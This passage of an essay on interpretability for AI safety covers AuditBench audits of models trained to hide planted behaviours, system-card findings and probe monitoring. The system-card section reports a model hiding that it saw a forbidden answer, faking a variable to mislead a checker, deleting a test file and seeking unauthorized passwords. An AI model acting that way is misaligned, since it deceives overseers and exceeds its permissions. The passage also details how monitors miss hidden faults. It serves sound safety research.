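Another commenter on Nanda's essay feared that people would trust interpretability to catch everything and make decisions on that basis. Suppose one model in ten is deceptive, and a scan detects 30 per cent of deceptive models and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the probability that a model is deceptive from 10 per cent to only 7.2 per cent. If a company released a model because of that result, but would otherwise have kept it under tighter control, the company might have been safer without the scan.

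The commenter proposed studying what the methods miss. One way is to plant a known fault in a model and see whether investigators can find it, as Anthropic has done. However, the detection rate may be misleadingly high if planted faults are easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

Better understanding could also help companies build more powerful models sooner. Sharkey and colleagues list improving how models are trained and run among the field's aims. Amodei says that Anthropic will try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, and invites competitors who dislike this to invest in it too. He argues that every advance makes faults easier to diagnose, but the effect on the pace of development could still be larger. The objection that interpretability speeds up development is hard to combine with the claim that large networks have no useful short explanations, since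 research that explains little is unlikely to speed up progress much.

### Interpretability as one layer of several

Nanda concludes that developers should combine many imperfect methods. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 per cent of deceptive models and an interpretability scan misses half. If their errors are independent, only 10 per cent of deceptive models escape both, half as many as with the tests alone. If the scan misses every model that the tests miss, it adds nothing. Interpretability can therefore be useful even if it is unreliable, as long as it catches some of the models that other methods miss.

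In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Nanda described himself as a convert to probes, which he called boring but effective. Robert Wiblin wrote in a summary of the interview that Nanda considered his most ambitious vision for the field "probably dead". Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that by December 2025 his team had moved from trying to understand whole models to work it could test on existing ones.

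Some critics doubt that interpretability is worth including even as one layer among several. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that other methods can probably do whatever people want from interpretability better, especially countering deception. Nanda partly agreed in 2025, when he ranked monitoring the chain of thought ahead of interpretability for early powerful systems. The commenter who works on control replied that the models most in need of control might reason in ways nobody could read. Astra's reasoning is shorter and more controllable, which makes that concern more pressing and weakens the case for relying on the chain of thought instead of interpretability.

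## What interpretability has contributed to safety work

If activations reveal dangers that behavioural tests miss, investigators who can examine activations should find more hidden faults than investigators who only talk to the model. Researchers have tested this on models with planted faults.

### Searching for planted faults

In one such experiment in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to seek high scores in ways its developers did not intend and to conceal this, then set four teams to investigate. Three of the teams found the hidden aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 experiment, investigators could not identify the models that deliberately did badly on tests by exchanging messages alone. The four teams and one model in the first experiment are too few to measure how much a tool helps, and a team cannot repeat the search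 once it knows the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent instead of the teams, and 56 models instead of one. Each model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Because the models often confessed when asked, the researchers then trained them not to, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

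The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if another language model judged at least one guess correct.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | 35.5% |
| model continues raw text, from many generated prompts | no | 58.0% |
| model writes the user's next message, from many generated prompts | no | 53.2% |
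| model must begin its reply with given words, from many generated prompts | no | 51.6% |
| steering towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work from the model's outputs. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, was counterproductive here. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults they did not have, and this misled the agent.

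Internal tools did help on some models. The five that the team tried, including honesty steering, raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations instead, and they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger secrecy training. The team had developed its tools on six of the 14 models in the group where internal tools helped, which may have inflated the gain.

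One of those six models was sceptical of proposed laws on AI. The agent identified this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone. A sparse autoencoder, which displayed features for AI governance and criticism of government, raised the count to eight. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words, raised it to 14, and two of the output-based tools raised it to 15. Another behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No internal tool helped to find this behaviour, but when the model had to write the user's next message, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent identified the behaviour from these messages in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

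The agent was responsible for some of the failures. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder displayed features for the format of competition problems, and the agent responded with general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the same evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap may narrow as agents improve.

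They also cite a success for internal tools. Julian Minder and colleagues gave an AI agent a model's activations from before and after some narrow extra training, and it inferred the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. But such training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, which supports the worry that planted faults are unusually easy to find. Most of the AuditBench team worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, but the team has released the models and the agent, so outsiders can repeat the comparison.

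### What system cards report from inside the models

A system card is the report on testing that a company publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was the first in which the company used tools from mechanistic interpretability. The card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) has a much longer account, in which Anthropic describes monitoring the model's activations during training.

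Anthropic selected autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and cheating. It then sampled transcripts from training and flagged any in which a feature was more active than in 99 per cent of a comparison set. For each feature, this rule would flag about one ordinary transcript in 100, so a flag is only a reason to read the transcript. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting ones, such as fiction about deceitful characters, and people read the most worrying. Anthropic corrected some of the training problems it found this way.

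In one transcript, an early version of the model was instructed not to read certain database records because they contained the answer. The model wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and submitted it without disclosing that it had seen it. It also widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion were active at that point, but any reader could have found the plan in the model's written reasoning. The activations were more informative about the search. No worrying feature was active when the model wrote it, which suggests that the leak was an accident.

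In another transcript, the model was asked to do a task without macros. It used them anyway and put an unused variable called "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The model wrote nothing about being graded, but an activation verbalizer, Anthropic's version of the activation oracle, described this line as a trick to mislead a checker.

Anthropic warns that verbalizers' descriptions can contain made-up details, and it did not test whether these internal states affected what the model wrote. In a similar case, where the model deleted a test file, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned grading at about 10 per cent of the tokens, but no autoencoder feature for grading was active. Anthropic was inclined to trust the descriptions because they mentioned grading so often, and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. This repetition is weak evidence by itself,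 since a verbalizer biased towards mentioning graders would also produce it.

Anthropic did make the kind of comparison needed to detect such a habit when it measured how often the model recognized tests. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, it found signs of recognition in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns, mostly without any mention in the text, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4 per cent. In about 2,700 turns from its own staff's coding sessions, the verbalizer found signs in only seven, so it evidently does not report recognition everywhere. But coding sessions are less dramatic than the simulated conversations, and Anthropic concedes that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes real use. A separate linear probe for test recognition was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

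### Steering a model away from recognizing a test

Anthropic tested whether recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour, which measuring how often it happens cannot establish. It recorded the activations of an early version of Mythos Preview on prompts about an agent that realizes it is in a test, and on similar prompts about an agent that does not. The difference between the average activations on the two sets of prompts is a direction for test recognition. Anthropic found directions for being monitored and for behaving differently when observed in the same way. It then reran its simulated conversations while subtracting one of these directions from the activations at every layer, about as strongly as it could without garbling the output.

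Any push on the activations might change behaviour, so Anthropic also used control directions from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Subtracting the directions related to testing made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. Cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model increased most. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with steering, the early version of Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without it. When Anthropic later steered Claude Opus 4.7, deception rose slightly more than in earlier models, but the effect was still modest.

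These results suggest that ordinary tests make the models look somewhat safer than they are. But asking "is this a test?" may also help a model notice that someone is trying to misuse it, in which case steering would weaken a defence that also works in real use. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses a similar result in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought this should not be hard to check. He also reports that steering made Opus 4.6 mention tests less but, at least under some conditions, had little effect on its unstated awareness of them. If so, the steered model was still partly aware of the test, and the experiment may underestimate the effect of removing that awareness altogether.

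Nanda said that plain steering had been more effective than complex methods in Anthropic's work on how Claude Sonnet recognizes tests. Such experiments are now more necessary, because Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier ones.

Steering also showed that a feature's label can be a poor guide to its effect. Mythos Preview once searched a computer's memory for passwords and keys it had no permission to use, while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Anthropic found that suppressing the feature led the model to use ordinary methods instead, while amplifying it often made the model stop and refuse, so both changes made the search less common. Steering with directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made destructive actions more likely, apparently because the model deliberated less first.

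Release decisions that depended on interpretability evidence are hard to find. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, interpretability indicated that the model was aware its reckless actions broke rules as it took them, but the company released the model.

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, but they can criticize the reports. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated how often that model recognized tests. It also objects that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same objection applies to the Mythos Preview verbalizer, which was an earlier version of the model it described.

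### Reading the words a model does not say

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a simpler way to put activations into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which words an activation tends to make a model say, either immediately or later in the text. Let $h$ be the vector that a transformer revises from layer to layer, and $W_U$ the fixed matrix that turns its final version into token scores. The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in $h$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the last layer's vector at that position and every later one, $t'$. It averages these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts:

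$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{scores}=W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell),$$

where norm rescales the vector as the model does before its output. The highest-scoring tokens form a list of words for that activation. Averaging removes effects that depend on one particular context and leaves the general tendency.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out $3^2-2$. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones, although neither word appeared in the output. In a second experiment, the model had to think of a sport and name it. The lens gave "Soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" direction with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

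The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so some link with the model's output is guaranteed. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a stricter test. They split the activation pattern for each concept into a part built from at most 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variance. They swapped one concept for another using each part separately, at equal strength. The lens part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, against 5 per cent for the remainder. When they stopped the remainder from bringing the concept back into the lens directions at later layers, its effect fell to zero.

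Gurnee and colleagues compare these directions to the global workspace, which a theory from neuroscience describes as a shared store that many brain processes can read. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters this store. When they suppressed the directions, a model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex internal reasoning. They do not claim that a transformer has the brain's feedback loops, and they take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

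The lens has some direct uses in safety work. During simulated tests of behaviour, it sometimes gave the words "fake" or "fictional", and removing the directions for those words could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not shown before. In a model trained to write malicious code, it gave "secretly" and "trick". The team also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model's behaviour improved even without interruptions, and removing directions such as "honest" and "integrity" largely reversed the improvement.

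An absence of suspicious words is much less informative. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, apart from some extensions, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It never captures more than 10 per cent of the variance of an activation. A model can do a great deal without the part that the lens captures, so harmful behaviour that needs no deliberate reasoning might never appear in the lens.

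The logit lens, an older method from 2020, applies $W_U$ directly to the intermediate vector, as if $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix. Gurnee and colleagues found that it captured much of the same structure, though less reliably in the earlier layers.

Outside scrutiny has mostly focused on the argument. Anthropic published several invited responses, which it introduces in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, who had helped develop the workspace theory, explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and that the paper changed partly in response. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model, which is evidence that the method works outside Claude, but not that the safety results hold there.

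### Probes as monitors

Companies would want to run a monitor on every request, so it has to add little computation. A linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B needs only 8,192 multiplications per token, compared with about 70 billion for the model itself.

False alarms are a bigger difficulty. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90 per cent of these while raising a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. In a million requests, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flag 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged requests would be harmful. That is far too many false alarms to block users automatically, but a slower and more accurate monitor could check the flagged requests, which make up about 1 per cent of the total.

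In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could improve on such probes. They trained detectors for harmful intent and tried them on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data, where they hoped detectors built from a few meaningful autoencoder features would work better. Ordinary linear probes did better, and the team described them as very good and needing little compute. The result was one reason the team gave autoencoders a lower priority.

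The test relied on the assumption that a detector generalizes better when it depends on only a few readable concepts. If that is false, even perfect features might not have helped, and the result would be weak evidence about whether autoencoders find the right ones. Still, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the study of 113 datasets by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion on other tasks. Simple methods did about as well as autoencoders at exposing misleading correlations and poor-quality data, although autoencoders had at first seemed good at this. The two studies are not independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

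Comparing probes with autoencoders does not show whether a probe works better than a second language model that reads the request. Deception is also harder to monitor than harmful requests. People can label harmful requests by reading them, but nobody has a large collection of cases in which a capable model is known to have deceived someone for its own ends. Researchers have to train probes on invented or provoked examples, and those probes may fail on real deception, as the pneumonia network failed in Indiana. Anthropic's probe for test recognition, which was noisy, had been built from invented prompts.

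### Usefulness or understanding

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned these lessons into a general policy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends choosing problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, and measuring progress on a proxy task, a test on today's models that stands in for the eventual goal. It advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and to design new ones only when these fail. It also allows curiosity-driven projects, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check the findings.

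If researchers had always followed this rule, they would have found out earlier that probes could match autoencoders. But critics worry that it would discourage work aimed at understanding models. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that research on internals takes extra work but has to compete with methods that skip that work, so only projects that raise a score survive, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. It adds that tools like activation verbalizers can fail both to raise a score and to improve understanding, because no one can trace which part of an activation produced the description, and the description may be invented.

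A comment on the DeepMind post makes a broader case for curiosity, arguing that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have known how their theories would change the world. This is true of some discoveries, but it does not help a funder choose among unproven research programmes, and it offers little to a company that must decide this year whether to release a model.

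Cammarata's essay of October 2026 gives a more specific reason to aim for full understanding. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay at length, Cammarata expects "deception" to consist of many smaller mechanisms that one probe direction would blur together. Cammarata also thinks that mapping a whole network may be easier than finding only those mechanisms, because each neuron researchers understand narrows down what its neighbours can be doing, as solved words do in a crossword. He calls the strongest version of this idea highly speculative. Mowshowitz considers the work important but does not think it means interpretability will soon be solved.

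Researchers could test the idea on AuditBench's public models by giving the agent descriptions of every neuron that the planted training had changed. To show a practical advantage, the agent would have to do better with those descriptions than the 58 per cent it achieved by having the models continue raw text.
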